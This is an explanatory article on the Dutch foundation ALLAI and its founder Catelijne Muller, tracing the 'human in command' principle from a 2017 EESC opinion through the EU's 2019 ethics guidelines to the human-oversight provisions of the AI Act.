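# ALLAI and the "human-in-command" approach to AI in Europe

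## ALLAI, its founders and the European bodies they advised

ALLAI is a Dutch foundation that promotes what it calls responsible AI. Catelijne Muller, a lawyer, founded it in 2018 with professors Virginia Dignum, who works on ethical and social AI, and Aimee van Wynsberghe, who works on the ethics of robotics and AI. On its website, ALLAI calls its approach "human-in-command", meaning that people should keep control of AI systems and decide whether, when and how to use them.

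ALLAI has only a handful of staff, but it features prominently in this account of European AI policy because of an opinion on AI that its founder, Muller, drafted in 2017, before the organisation existed. Muller wrote it for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union, and it brought the phrase "human in command" into EU policy.

### The EESC and Muller's seat in it

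The EESC is an advisory body and cannot pass, amend or block laws. LPSK, a Lithuanian trade union confederation, explains in its notice *The inaugural plenary session of the European Economic and Social Committee* (2025) that the committee gives opinions on draft EU laws when the European Commission, the European Parliament or the Council (the ministers of the member states) asks for them. It can also issue opinions without being asked. These are called own-initiative opinions, and Muller's 2017 text was one.

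Governments propose the members and the Council appoints them for five years. Members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and the rest of civil society, and sit in three matching groups. For example, the Dutch list in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1911* (2025) includes officials of the main employers' federation and of three union federations, an adviser to a farmers' organisation, and a programme manager from a gender-equality platform.

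For each opinion, one member acts as rapporteur, writing the draft and steering it to a vote, and so has a good deal of influence over the wording. The committee issues the adopted text in its own name. Any authority the text has comes from this, because lawmakers know that representatives of business and labour have voted on the same words. Lawmakers may still ignore it, and the rapporteur has no influence over what they do with it.

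Muller sits in the Workers' Group as a representative of VCP, a Dutch union federation for professionals, rather than of ALLAI. She joined no later than the first half of 2016, since *The EESC priorities during the Dutch presidency*, the European Economic and Social Committee's brochure for the Dutch Council presidency in those months, lists her. The Council of the European Union dates that term from September 2015 to September 2020. The Council appointed her again in September 2025 for a term that runs to 20 September 2030, and EU Whoiswho, the EU's official directory, listed her as a member on 8 June 2026.

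In Verbond van Verzekeraars' *People need to stay in control with AI*, an interview that the Dutch insurers' association published in about 2020, she describes herself as a science-minded person who ended up in law. She says she read some articles about AI and thought that somebody ought to keep an eye on it before it went wrong. She then worked on the EESC report with Robert Went of the WRR, a council that advises the Dutch government. They identified eleven areas of society that AI would affect, including work, education, weapons and democracy. By her account, the European discussion about whether and how to make AI policy started immediately afterwards. She may well be right, but she is judging the effect of her own report, and the timing alone does not show that the report prompted the discussion.

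According to LobbyFacts' *Stichting ALLAI Nederland*, a copy of ALLAI's entry in the EU's register of lobbying organisations, Muller chaired the EESC's temporary study group on AI from 2018 to 2020. She also wrote the EESC's opinion on the Commission's White Paper on AI, the policy paper that preceded the EU's AI law.

### The High-Level Expert Group and the launch of ALLAI

In 2018 the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from outside the institution. In the insurers' interview, Muller calls it an independent advisory body assigned to write ethical guidelines and make recommendations on investment and regulation. The group presented its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and delivered its policy and investment recommendations that June. Like the EESC, it could only advise, but its advice could reach legislation more directly than an unrequested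 opinion because the Commission, which proposes EU laws, had asked for it.

All three founders of ALLAI belonged to the group. *ALLAI*, a short profile on the AI news site AIhub, notes that they were its Dutch members. ALLAI's register entry also credits them as co-rapporteurs of the group's first three deliverables. Organisations write these entries themselves, so this is ALLAI's own account of its founders' role. Because the group had 52 members, it is hard to say how much the three contributed to any text.

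ALLAI grew out of this membership. In early October 2018, Muller announced in *Why Entire society needs to be involved in AI* that the three would set up "ALLAI Nederland", which she called the first national alliance in Europe to bring all stakeholders together on responsible AI. It launched on 11 October on the main stage of World Summit AI, a conference in Amsterdam.

In her announcement, she also argues that AI can make farming more sustainable, transport safer and medical treatment better, but that society will get these benefits only if it also deals with the problems, which range from privacy and labour to warfare and superintelligence. She writes that companies cannot do this alone, and that governments, unions, employers, scientists, consumers, hospitals and schools all have to take part because AI affects all of them. Her examples are a cancer survivor who owes her life to a system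 that found her tumour early, and a radiologist who wonders how long before the same system takes her job.

The patient and the radiologist make a good case for including more people, but they also show the idea's weakness. The two may want different things from the same machine. Someone still has to decide after all parties have been heard, and Muller does not explain how an alliance of everyone would choose between them.

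### What ALLAI argues for

ALLAI defines responsible AI as lawful, ethically aligned and "socio-technically robust". Lawful AI respects existing laws, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ethically aligned AI fits values such as freedom, dignity, autonomy and health. Socio-technically robust AI is safe, explainable, fair and inclusive, and the term covers the people and organisations around a system as well as the software. ALLAI's programme closely resembles the EU expert group's guidelines, which Muller summarises with nearly the same three conditions.

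The tests overlap, and Muller admits that it is hard to draw a sharp line between ethics and law. An example from the insurers' interview shows why she wants both. A municipality's software for detecting benefit fraud flags a resident, who asks how it reached that result. The official knows only that the system produced it. Muller argues that Dutch law obliges the municipality to explain itself, and it cannot. For her this raises a legal question, whether the municipality may do this, and an ethical one, whether we want systems of this kind. The ethical question would remain even if a lawyer found a way around the legal one.

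The best-known objection to this approach is that it would make Europe fall behind the United States and China. ALLAI responded in March 2019 with a post. In its title, as given in ALLAI's news list, ALLAI denies that there is an AI race and adds that, if there is one, it is "the wrong one to run". Muller made the same case in interviews around that time. In *ALLAI makes responsible artificial intelligence the norm*, published by SIDN, the company that runs the Dutch .nl internet domain, she says that people should ask how they can work together on responsible AI, not who can develop AI fastest.

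The insurers' association pressed Muller harder in its interview. That morning, a Dutch financial newspaper had reported doctors' complaints that European privacy rules were holding back medical research and that the country was falling behind America. Muller called this a dangerous discussion. She said doctors can do more with patient data within the rules than they think, but give up too quickly because they don't know what the rules allow. She wanted clearer rules. She also argued that once Europe, a market of some 500 million consumers, sets standards, American and Chinese companies will have to meet them to sell there. She expected AI rules to spread abroad as European privacy law had.

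Muller's reply is reasonable, but it does not quite show that there is no race. When she says that Europe is "at the forefront" of responsible AI and that foreign firms will have to follow, she is also describing a contest, over standards instead of speed. She concedes, too, that the United States was far ahead in AI for consumers. A researcher could check the claim about doctors by counting how many abandoned projects the law would have permitted, but Muller offers no figures.

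Her view of the technology also reflects its time. She had in mind AI that did one thing well, such as playing Go, and would not suddenly make a medical diagnosis. Within a few years, companies were selling language models that one customer could use to write computer code and another to ask about a rash. Such tools make it harder for an organisation to decide whether, when and how to use AI, because buying one no longer determines what it will be used for.

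### What ALLAI does and who pays for it

ALLAI advises policymakers as part of its work. It sent the Commission comments on its White Paper and on its first outline of an AI law. In June 2020 it met Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, to discuss the European approach to AI. Muller gave evidence to a committee of the Dutch parliament in October 2019. In June 2023 ALLAI (2023) announced that she had joined an expert group on AI incidents at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

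Another part is practical help. In March 2019 ALLAI introduced a Responsible AI Program for companies and public bodies, which SIDN describes in some detail. It has three modules:

- The organisation's people examine together what AI could do for them and what legal, ethical and social trouble it could bring.
- A survey across the organisation maps the AI it already uses, and ALLAI's method then assesses each application's legal and ethical standing and its effects on staff and outsiders.
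- The organisation writes a strategy, with advice and tools for its internal procedures.

Muller told SIDN that enquiries had come from Germany, Italy, Sweden and Norway, and that not every organisation was ready for all three modules. The following year ALLAI reported that it had turned the EU guidelines into an ethical charter for the Dutch insurance sector.

ALLAI also joins research and teaching projects. It took part in a project funded by Erasmus+, the EU's education programme, to develop university teaching material on trustworthy AI. In 2023 it took on the trustworthy-AI role in VASCUL-AID, a medical research project with €6.4 million of EU funding. LAB42's *ALLAI*, an undated profile on a University of Amsterdam site, lists data scientists, legal scholars, ethicists and behavioural scientists among the people ALLAI draws on. In 2025 and 2026 the founders' most visible formal tie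 to EU policymaking is Muller's renewed seat in the EESC.

ALLAI is a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation, which has no shareholders. At least part of its start-up money came from a grant by SIDN Fund, which had made responsible AI its theme for 2018. SIDN does not give the amount. The €6.4 million for VASCUL-AID was for the whole project, so it does not show ALLAI's income. ALLAI joined the EU register in October 2020 as a non-governmental organisation. It declared five people doing the work of three full-time staff, but no lobbying costs and no financial data. The registration had lapsed by May 2022.

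ALLAI argues for rules and also helps organisations to follow them. Its founders helped to write the EU guidelines, and ALLAI introduced its programme for putting such principles into practice less than two weeks before it announced the final text. More rules, or stricter ones, would plausibly increase demand for this kind of help, so ALLAI is an interested party when it says that regulation is needed. The evidence does not show that this interest explains its position. Muller took the position in 2017, before ALLAI existed, and without accounts nobody can tell whether the advisory work earns much, or anything. The practical work may even improve the policy advice, since people who have tried to map a company's AI systems know which duties are workable.

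Muller wrote the EESC's opinion on the White Paper, and ALLAI sent the Commission its own comments on the same document. She and her co-founders also sat in the expert group whose three conditions ALLAI promotes. The EESC, the expert group and ALLAI recommend much the same thing, but they do not seem to have reached that conclusion independently, because the same people contributed to the work of all three.

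### The AI Act in outline

Most of this advice eventually concerned the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties according to the risk of an AI use. The Act prohibits a few uses, such as certain forms of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, only if they meet set requirements, including human oversight. Both the company that provides such a system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its work, have duties. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, have to document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce wider risks. Most other AI faces light duties or none. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, which represents their governments, each worked out changes. The three institutions then negotiated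 a common text, which Parliament and Council adopted in 2024. Neither the EESC nor ALLAI had a vote, but they could try to persuade those who did by publishing opinions and analyses, as ALLAI did in March 2023 with a paper on the Council's version.

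## What "human in command" means: the 2017 opinion and the 2019 ethics guidelines

On 31 May 2017 the EESC adopted the opinion Muller had drafted, by 159 votes to 3 with 14 abstentions. *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the committee's record of the opinion, describes its subject as the consequences of AI for the single market, production, consumption, employment and society. The opinion fills only nine pages of the EU's Official Journal, so Muller could raise many problems but examine few in depth.

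*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Stix, 2021) lists the 2017 opinion's eleven areas of concern: ethics; safety; privacy; transparency and accountability; work; education and skills; equality and inclusiveness; law and regulations; governance and democracy; warfare; and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

The first of the committee's main requests is an ethical code for developing, deploying and using AI. In the body of the opinion, the committee asks for a single code for the whole world. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller asks for "a pan-European ethical code", which the EU could draw up by itself. She also wants European standards for AI like those for food and household appliances. The comparison works better for safety than for ethics, because there is no agreed way to test whether a system respects human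 dignity, which the committee wanted the code to protect, as there is to test whether a toaster overheats.

The committee also wanted a European AI infrastructure of open-source learning environments, places to test systems in realistic conditions, and good public data. Its reason was that five American companies (Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft) held most of the platforms, data and know-how. It backed the call by Human Rights Watch and other organisations for a ban on autonomous weapons, and asked the United Nations to discuss AI in cyberwarfare as well. In the detailed part of the opinion, the committee is a little more cautious. It supports the call, but then says that a ban deserves serious study.

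### Three senses of the phrase

The committee uses "human in command" four times in the opinion, and Muller used the term more broadly when she presented the opinion to the press. Across these uses, the term has three senses: control over machines, a worker's autonomy on the job, and society's choice of whether to use AI at all.

The plainest meaning of "human in command" is that people control machines. The EESC recommends a human-in-command approach in the summary of its 2017 opinion (point 1.6) and again near the end (point 3.42). In the English wording of a later EESC position paper (2019), the approach means that "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times".

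Just before the second of those passages, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the official Polish version of the EESC's opinion, reports Stephen Hawking's view that AI able to do any mental task would mean the end of humanity, because it would then develop faster than people could follow. Some experts therefore wanted a "kill switch" or reset button for a system that had escaped control. The committee neither accepts nor rejects the switch. In response to the fear Hawking describes, it recommends human in command, which also covers how people develop and deploy a system.

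Requiring that people retain control is a broader answer than a kill switch, but it states the result everyone wants without saying how to achieve it. Engineers can at least debate whether a kill switch would work. If Hawking was right about the speed, the committee does not explain how people would keep control of something they cannot follow.

The committee called the debate on superintelligence important but less urgent than the debate on what existing AI already does, which it said was being overshadowed. That priority made sense in 2017 for a body of employers and unions, whose members were already dealing with software that allocated shifts and assessed loan applications. But the committee offered no evidence that one debate was crowding out the other, and the two need not compete. It asked for systems that people can understand, check and explain afterwards, which would help both a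 rejected mortgage applicant and anyone trying to control a far more powerful machine. It also wanted experts and civil society to watch for sudden leaps in ability that might signal general AI.

The opinion discusses workers' autonomy in its passages on jobs and education (points 3.25 and 3.27). The EESC favours systems that complement people instead of replacing them. It wants workers to help develop these systems, so that the tools are useful and the people using them keep enough autonomy, control and pleasure in their work. It also says schools should prepare children for this from an early age. The Polish translators evidently noticed that the term's meaning changes. They leave "human-in-command" in English in brackets throughout, but put it after a phrase for human control in the general recommendations and after "autonomy and control" in the passages on work.

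The difference matters because someone can control a machine without the worker having any say. If a warehouse manager can switch off the scheduling software at any moment, people control the machine, as point 1.6 requires, but the order pickers may still have to follow the route and pace it sets all day. The committee had this kind of job in mind when it warned that algorithms were already assigning work without human intervention, and that workers could lose important skills.

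ALLAI later centred its programme on "human in command" in the sense of society's choice. In the EESC press release, Muller says that people should have not only technical control of AI but also command of "if, when and how AI is used". She argues that it is up to us to decide whether we want AI to do certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions. By the autumn of 2018 she was calling "human in command" her "mantra" and explaining it in almost the same words.

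The opinion contains this idea but does not call it "human in command". In point 3.12 the EESC says that somebody must determine which decisions people may leave to AI and when a human should step in. Later it asks governments, employers and unions to consider which tasks people want to keep doing themselves, as well as what AI can do. So 159 members voted for the idea, though Muller gave it the name. The committee's 2019 position paper returns to the narrower meaning, which covers only control over machines.

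Muller also leaves open who "us" is. A hospital board might decide, after a proper public debate, to let AI read all its scans. Society would have chosen how to use AI, but the radiologists would have lost control of their work. Muller wanted both society and workers to be in command, and the opinion does not settle which should take priority when they conflict.

### The argument against legal personality for robots

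If machines are to remain machines, the law should presumably not treat them as persons. The EESC openly disagreed with the European Parliament on this point. In paragraph 59(f) of its February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the Parliament had asked the Commission to consider giving advanced robots a legal status as "electronic persons", which could themselves be liable for damage they caused. A legal person is anything that the law allows to hold rights and owe duties of its own, such as a company. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU, also objected to this paragraph.

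According to the World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017), the Parliament worried that a robot able to learn might cause harm that its maker could not have foreseen, and that ordinary liability rules would not cover it. EU law already made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, as COMECE points out. But a victim still has to show that the product was defective, which is hard if the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned dangerous behaviour afterwards.

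The EESC opposes making robots "electronic persons" because this would weaken the preventive effect of liability law. Liability law compensates victims, but it also prevents harm, because a maker who expects to pay for accidents takes more care. If the robot becomes liable instead, the maker no longer carries that risk and has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. The committee adds that people could abuse the new legal form. It also rejects the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a human being is always ultimately responsible for a company. It advises finding out first whether existing liability law can cope, and looking for new legal solutions only if it cannot.

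The deterrence argument depends on who funds the robot. If the law let makers sell robots with no money, victims would get nothing and makers would have little to fear, as the committee says. But lawmakers could require makers to insure each robot, with premiums that rise after every accident. Carelessness would then still cost makers money, and much of the moral hazard would disappear. This does little to justify treating robots as legal persons, however, because the law could impose the same insurance requirement on makers or owners directly, and legal personality would add a defendant but no money.

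The company argument is weaker, because a human being does not always answer for a company's debts. Shareholders in a limited company normally lose only what they put in, and when the company goes bankrupt, its victims may go unpaid even though everyone behind it is alive and solvent. Courts can sometimes hold directors or owners personally liable, but this is the exception.

The committee would have done better to make a narrower claim, because the comparison with companies that it dismissed supports its side. A threat against a company can change how the people who run it behave, since they can lose their money, their jobs or in some cases their liberty. A fine can't deter a robot. People have also long used limited companies with few assets to keep liabilities away from their own property, which supports the committee's fear of abuse.

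Robohub's *Livestream* (2017), a notice on a robotics news site on the day of the debate, announced that the committee would express conflicting views, especially on legal personality. Only three members voted against the final text, so few can have thought the issue important enough to reject the whole opinion. The EU has since continued to treat AI systems as products and has not created electronic persons. That is what the committee wanted, though many others had also objected to electronic personhood.

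### Earlier uses of the phrase

The link between responsibility and command, like the wording itself, is older than the 2017 opinion. Charles Billings, a doctor and researcher at NASA, studied how automated flight systems affect pilots. His *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) set out a concept and guidelines for designing these systems around people. *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) quotes his "first principles", which start from the premise that humans are responsible for outcomes in human-machine systems. From this he draws the axiom that "Humans must be in command of human-machine systems".

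In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Sidney Dekker, a professor who writes on safety, recalls Billings applying this to air traffic control. Billings points out that the human controller will take the blame if something goes wrong, and that nobody can fairly be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. He concluded that people who have to answer for a machine must have command of it, whereas the EESC, reasoning in the opposite direction about robots, concluded that the makers must go on answering for their machines because they had command of them.

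Even the question of whether to automate at all has a precedent in aviation. *The Future Flight Deck*, a commentary from the British pilots' body Air Pilots, praises the advice that designers should ask "not whether a function can be automated, but whether it should be". This is close to Muller's "if", although she was talking about society rather than cockpit design.

The phrase "human in command" also appears in the title of *The Human in Command*, a book that came out of a NATO workshop of the same name in June 1998, where officers and scientists discussed military command. The book is about people commanding an organisation, so it resembles Muller's principle more in name than in content.

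The opinion therefore did not coin the phrase, and Billings had already tied command of machines to responsibility for them. There is no evidence that Muller took it from him, NATO or any other source. "In command" is ordinary English for a captain's authority, and two people could easily apply it to computers independently. She can fairly claim to have brought it into EU policy on AI and widened it to cover society's choice.

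### Three forms of oversight in the 2019 guidelines

The phrase quickly reached the Commission's advisers. In March 2018 the Commission announced that it would set up an expert group on AI. According to the Brussels news site EU Reporter, Muller thought the decision fully took up the opinion's requests, including the ethical code. Stix calls the opinion one of the "inflection points" in the EU's idea of itself as a leader in ethical AI. But the Commission had other sources for the idea. Stix also describes a statement from its own ethics advisers, dated 9 March 2018, that called for common ethical principles for AI.

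The High-Level Expert Group that followed had 23 members from industry, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society, by Stix's count. In the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019, the group listed three ways of achieving human oversight: human in command, and two terms engineers already used, human in the loop and human on the loop.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A city receives 20,000 benefit claims a year, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its AI system for flagging suspicious claims catches 180 of the fraudulent ones, but it also flags 990 (5%) of the 19,800 honest ones. About 85% of the 1,170 flagged claims are therefore honest.

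Human in the loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. In the city, an official reads each of the 1,170 flagged files before anyone loses money. If the officials make no mistakes, they clear all 990 honest claimants, but those claimants still have to wait for their payments during the investigation. The expert group did not recommend this arrangement everywhere, noting that intervention in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable.

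Human on the loop means a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor it once it runs. The city's software now suspends payments by itself, and a supervisor watches the results, but no official reads every file. One month she sees that flags have doubled in a single neighbourhood, so she stops the system until the engineers find out why. Before the launch, she could also have asked them for a stricter threshold, which would have flagged fewer honest people but missed a few more frauds.

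Human in command is a wider idea, which the guidelines describe as the ability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use it in a particular situation. In the city, somebody would have to ask whether catching 180 frauds is worth putting 990 honest people under suspicion. The council might use the system only for large claims, or use it instead to find residents who are entitled to money and have not asked for it. It might also conclude that a clearer application form would prevent more wrong payments than any software, and cancel the contract.

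Of the three terms, only "human in command" makes the choice to use a system part of oversight. The older terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", cover officials and supervisors who look after a system that somebody has already chosen. They can do that work perfectly without considering whether the system should be used.

Human in command does not make the other two unnecessary. A council could debate the matter thoroughly, decide to use the system and let it suspend payments with no official reading the files. The council would have exercised command over the system as a whole, but a claimant whose payment was wrongly stopped would find nobody able to restore it. The guidelines include the ability to override a decision as only one of several things human in command can involve. They also don't specify who should be in command. In the city, it could be the elected council or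 the manager who signs the software contract, and the difference might matter to the 990 claimants.

A few months after the EESC's vote, *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) raised a similar worry about relying on experts. Keeping a person in the loop is useful, partly because somebody will then bear the consequences of mistakes and so has a reason to avoid them. But the term "human in the loop" suggests that putting an expert in place solves the problem of regulation. An expert can apply the city's fraud policy without having any right to decide how much suspicion its residents should put up with.

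The expert group's distinctions are often lost in general use. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers often use "human in the loop" interchangeably with terms for other kinds of human involvement. It can mean a person who labels examples while a system is learning, which is a different job from checking decisions about benefits. The paper also distinguishes the human oversight that the AI Act requires from a human in the loop.

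The term "human in command" has lost some of its meaning in the same way. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, cite the EU guidelines and at first describe it as authority over a system's objectives. In their main example, though, an AI system predicts safety risks in a clinical trial, and a researcher approves, changes or rejects each recommendation. They conclude that human in command gives people "the final say". By that standard, the city would have a human in command if an official could reject a flag, even if the council never asked whether it should be screening claims with AI.

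## The AI Act: what Muller and ALLAI asked for and what the law says

Before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Muller argued in work for the Council of Europe that some uses of AI could harm human rights even when the software does what its makers intend. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, and all its members have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. It had set up a committee to study a possible treaty on AI, and ALLAI's *The Impact of AI on Human Rights* describes how the committee formally engaged ALLAI for advice.

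Muller (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Rights*, examines which Convention rights AI affects. Software that predicts crime, for example, searches for traits that people share with others in past cases, such as an address, debts or the behaviour of friends. Police may then suspect someone who has given them no reason to, although an arrest requires reasonable suspicion of that particular person. Muller finds no sound scientific evidence that software can read emotions from faces or voices, and she points out that EU privacy law may not cover such software. The special protection for biometric data applies only to data that can identify someone, so it may not apply to a camera used to detect boredom in a classroom without identifying the pupils.

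For uses like these, Muller proposes "question zero", which is whether society wants the use at all and, if so, on what terms. This turns society's choice, the widest sense of "human in command", into a test lawmakers could apply before they discuss safeguards. Her possible answers range from new human rights, including a right to human oversight over AI, to a ban. Her "red lines", uses that may call for a ban or strict limits, include mass surveillance, social scoring, the indiscriminate use of facial recognition and "human-AI interfaces". She does not explain the last term, which could cover anything from brain implants to chat windows.

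Muller suggested a framework convention, and the Council of Europe adopted one on AI in 2024. Its Article 16 obliges governments to assess whether they need a moratorium or a ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights. That is close to question zero, although each government answers it for itself. In December 2020, ALLAI's *The Council of Europe report* had announced that Muller's study would serve as a basis for a possible treaty. The study appeared in a volume with several other contributions, so its influence on the convention is hard to measure.

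### The EESC's objections to the proposal

After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Parliament and the Council both asked the EESC for an opinion, and Muller drafted it. EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the German text of the opinion, records a vote of 225 for and 3 against, with 6 abstentions, on 22 September 2021. The committee welcomed the proposal's focus on health, safety and fundamental rights but had two objections to how the Commission had built it.

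The opinion's central objection was that the proposal assumed AI could largely replace human decision-making once a system met the requirements for its level of risk, according to the EESC's press release, *AI in Europe*. For example, a bank could use software that scores mortgage applicants if the supplier had checked the data, documented the system and provided for oversight. The proposal did not oblige the bank to consider whether a person should decide who gets a mortgage.

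The committee wanted AI to improve human decisions instead of replacing them. It asked that the Act reserve "certain decisions" for people, particularly decisions with a moral component, legal implications or a societal impact. It named justice, policing, social services, health care, housing, finance, employment and education. The EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, the official English summary, presents this request as a consequence of the human-in-command approach.

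The European Commission answered the opinion point by point. On this request, it replied that the proposal already required human oversight, and that laws for each sector normally determine which decisions people must make. Only a judge, for example, can issue a judgment. In its reply on AI at work, the Commission added that the Act did not prescribe "how and whether the technology may be used" there or in other sectors. The Commission saw the Act mainly as a product safety law, whereas Muller's principle is largely about whether AI may be used.

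The committee had found a real gap in the law. The judge is the Commission's easiest example, since no comparable rule requires a human to decide who is refused a mortgage or chosen as a tenant. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, but it has exceptions, for instance where the decision is necessary for a contract. In those cases, the person can ask for human intervention only after the software has decided.

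It did not say how to fill it, however. Almost every decision in a bank or a hospital has legal implications or a moral component, and a rule covering all of them might stop a bank from letting software approve a €200 overdraft. A rule that only a person may refuse a mortgage would have been easier to write into law and to defend.

The committee also objected to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the proposal. It warned that listing could "normalise and mainstream" practices that many people still criticise, such as exam software that tracks students' eye movements, keystrokes and background noise. A school with doubts about such software might drop them on seeing the EU's conformity mark on the product. *EESC approves Catelijne Muller's Opinion on the EU AI Act*, a short legal commentary, quotes the opinion as calling the societal benefits of some listed practices "questionable or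 lacking".

This is plausible, but leaving a practice off the list would not have banned it. Exam software was already on sale, and without the listing its suppliers would have had fewer duties. The objection is a stronger argument for banning particular practices, which the committee also requested. Lawmakers addressed the worry in recital 63 of the final Act, which explains that a system's high-risk status does not make its use lawful under other laws. However, few headteachers are likely to read the recital before buying software. Recitals also explain a law without being binding by themselves.

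### The requests and the adopted text

The Commission turned down most of the committee's requests in its reply. Parliament and the Council then changed the proposal, and on several points the Act of 2024 is closer to the EESC's position than to the Commission's.

| What the EESC requested | What the Commission replied | What the Act of 2024 provides |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on social scoring by private organisations as well as public authorities | Public authorities have more power over people, and their scores may affect a whole population | Article 5 bans it for both, if the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context |
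| A ban on biometric recognition in public and private spaces, except for authentication in specific cases | A ban on live identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions, is enough | Article 5 contains that ban, with exceptions. It also bans untargeted scraping of facial images for databases and the use of biometrics to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. Other remote identification is high-risk |
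| A ban on emotion recognition, except in cases such as some health uses | It can help blind or autistic people, so users should only have to disclose it | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is high-risk, and deployers must tell people about it |
| A definition of AI without the list of techniques in Annex I | The list gives legal certainty | Article 3 has no list. An AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs |
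| Outside assessment of all high-risk systems | There are too few qualified assessors, and checks across the board may be disproportionate | Article 43 lets suppliers assess most Annex III systems themselves. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and regulated products follow the procedures for their sector |
| A complaints and redress mechanism | Existing laws already offer remedies | Article 85 lets people and organisations complain to a supervisory authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
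| Coverage of systems already in use | This would be disproportionate and often technically impossible | Article 111 exempts most older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The bans cover old systems too |
| Certain decisions reserved to people | This is a matter for the laws of each sector | No article does this. Article 14 requires human oversight, and recital 61 explains that final decisions in court must remain human |

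The definition is a mixed success for the EESC. The committee's own wording covered software that automatically generates outputs for goals set by people. Without a list of techniques, that could include a payroll program. Lawmakers dropped the list, as the committee had asked, but they also required systems to infer how to produce their outputs, which excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

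The Act also provides only part of the redress the committee had in mind. A rejected mortgage applicant can complain to the authority and ask the bank what part the software played in the decision. The Act does not entitle her to compensation or a new decision, so she still depends on other laws for those, as the Commission had argued.

The committee got very little of the outside assessment it wanted. It feared that self-assessment would turn complex requirements into checklists on which a supplier only had to tick "yes" or "no". The Commission relied on authorities to catch bad systems after they went on sale. That may work if the authorities have enough staff, but people can be harmed before a system is caught.

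### How human oversight works under Article 14

Article 14 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system or tells the deployer which ones to adopt. In the bank, the employees who oversee the mortgage software must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

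- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the scores correctly
- disregard or reverse a score, or decide not to use the system in a particular case
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop

Under Article 26, the bank must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

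The power not to use the system in a particular case closely resembles part of the expert group's definition of human in command. But Article 14 only ensures that people can intervene, without obliging them to make the decision. Under this article, the bank could use a human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which the software rejects applicants while an employee monitors the results and steps in when something looks wrong. The EESC's request could have led to a rule requiring an employee to make certain decisions herself, even if the software performs perfectly.

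The Act comes closest to such a rule in its requirements for remote biometric identification. If a camera system matches a passer-by to a wanted person, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt the police, border guards and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

Article 14 also assumes that the bank has chosen to use scoring software. Article 27 comes closer to question zero because it requires public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that assess creditworthiness, to study the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe the risks and what they will do if these occur, and report the results to the authority. A bank that has done this may use the system even if it has recorded serious doubts.

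Lawmakers did give suppliers an incentive to leave decisions to people. Article 6, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *CHAPTER III*, exempts a listed system from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Software that only checks whether a mortgage file is complete could qualify. A supplier can therefore avoid many duties by keeping its product in a supporting role, but it may still sell one that does more.

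### General-purpose AI and the argument about innovation

The EESC adopted its opinion more than a year before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI familiar to the public. By 2023 lawmakers were arguing over whether general-purpose models should have their own rules. One argument for separate rules was that developers do not know what their customers will use a model for, so they cannot tell which risk category it belongs to.

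Muller's *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (2023), written for a hearing of the German parliament's digital committee on 24 May, answered with an idea from product safety law. Developers should consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of their systems. If a developer can foresee that hospitals will build its model into a high-risk system, the model should meet the high-risk requirements. She thought one could even argue for holding such models to a higher standard than other AI, because a fault in one widely used model spreads to every product built on it.

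She also argued that placing few duties on developers could itself hold back innovation. The companies that build on their models would have to make the finished systems comply, which small firms may find too expensive or even technically impossible. This is convincing for training data, since a start-up cannot examine data it has never seen, but less so for risks that depend on how a model is used. The maker of a hospital triage tool, for example, is better placed than the model's developer to test how the tool treats patients.

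Foreseeability would also exclude few general-purpose models, since almost all of them have a foreseeable high-risk use. Muller accepted that such systems might always have to meet the high-risk requirements, even inside a harmless product, and argued that this would raise their quality. In a preliminary check, ALLAI found that not knowing the eventual use would make only a few requirements difficult for developers to meet. ALLAI did not examine whether anyone could meet the requirements at all, which matters for models that Muller called "poorly understood".

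Lawmakers chose separate rules. Developers must document their models, give information to the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. This is less than Muller wanted, but it resembles the proposals from Parliament's committees that she had welcomed in the same statement.

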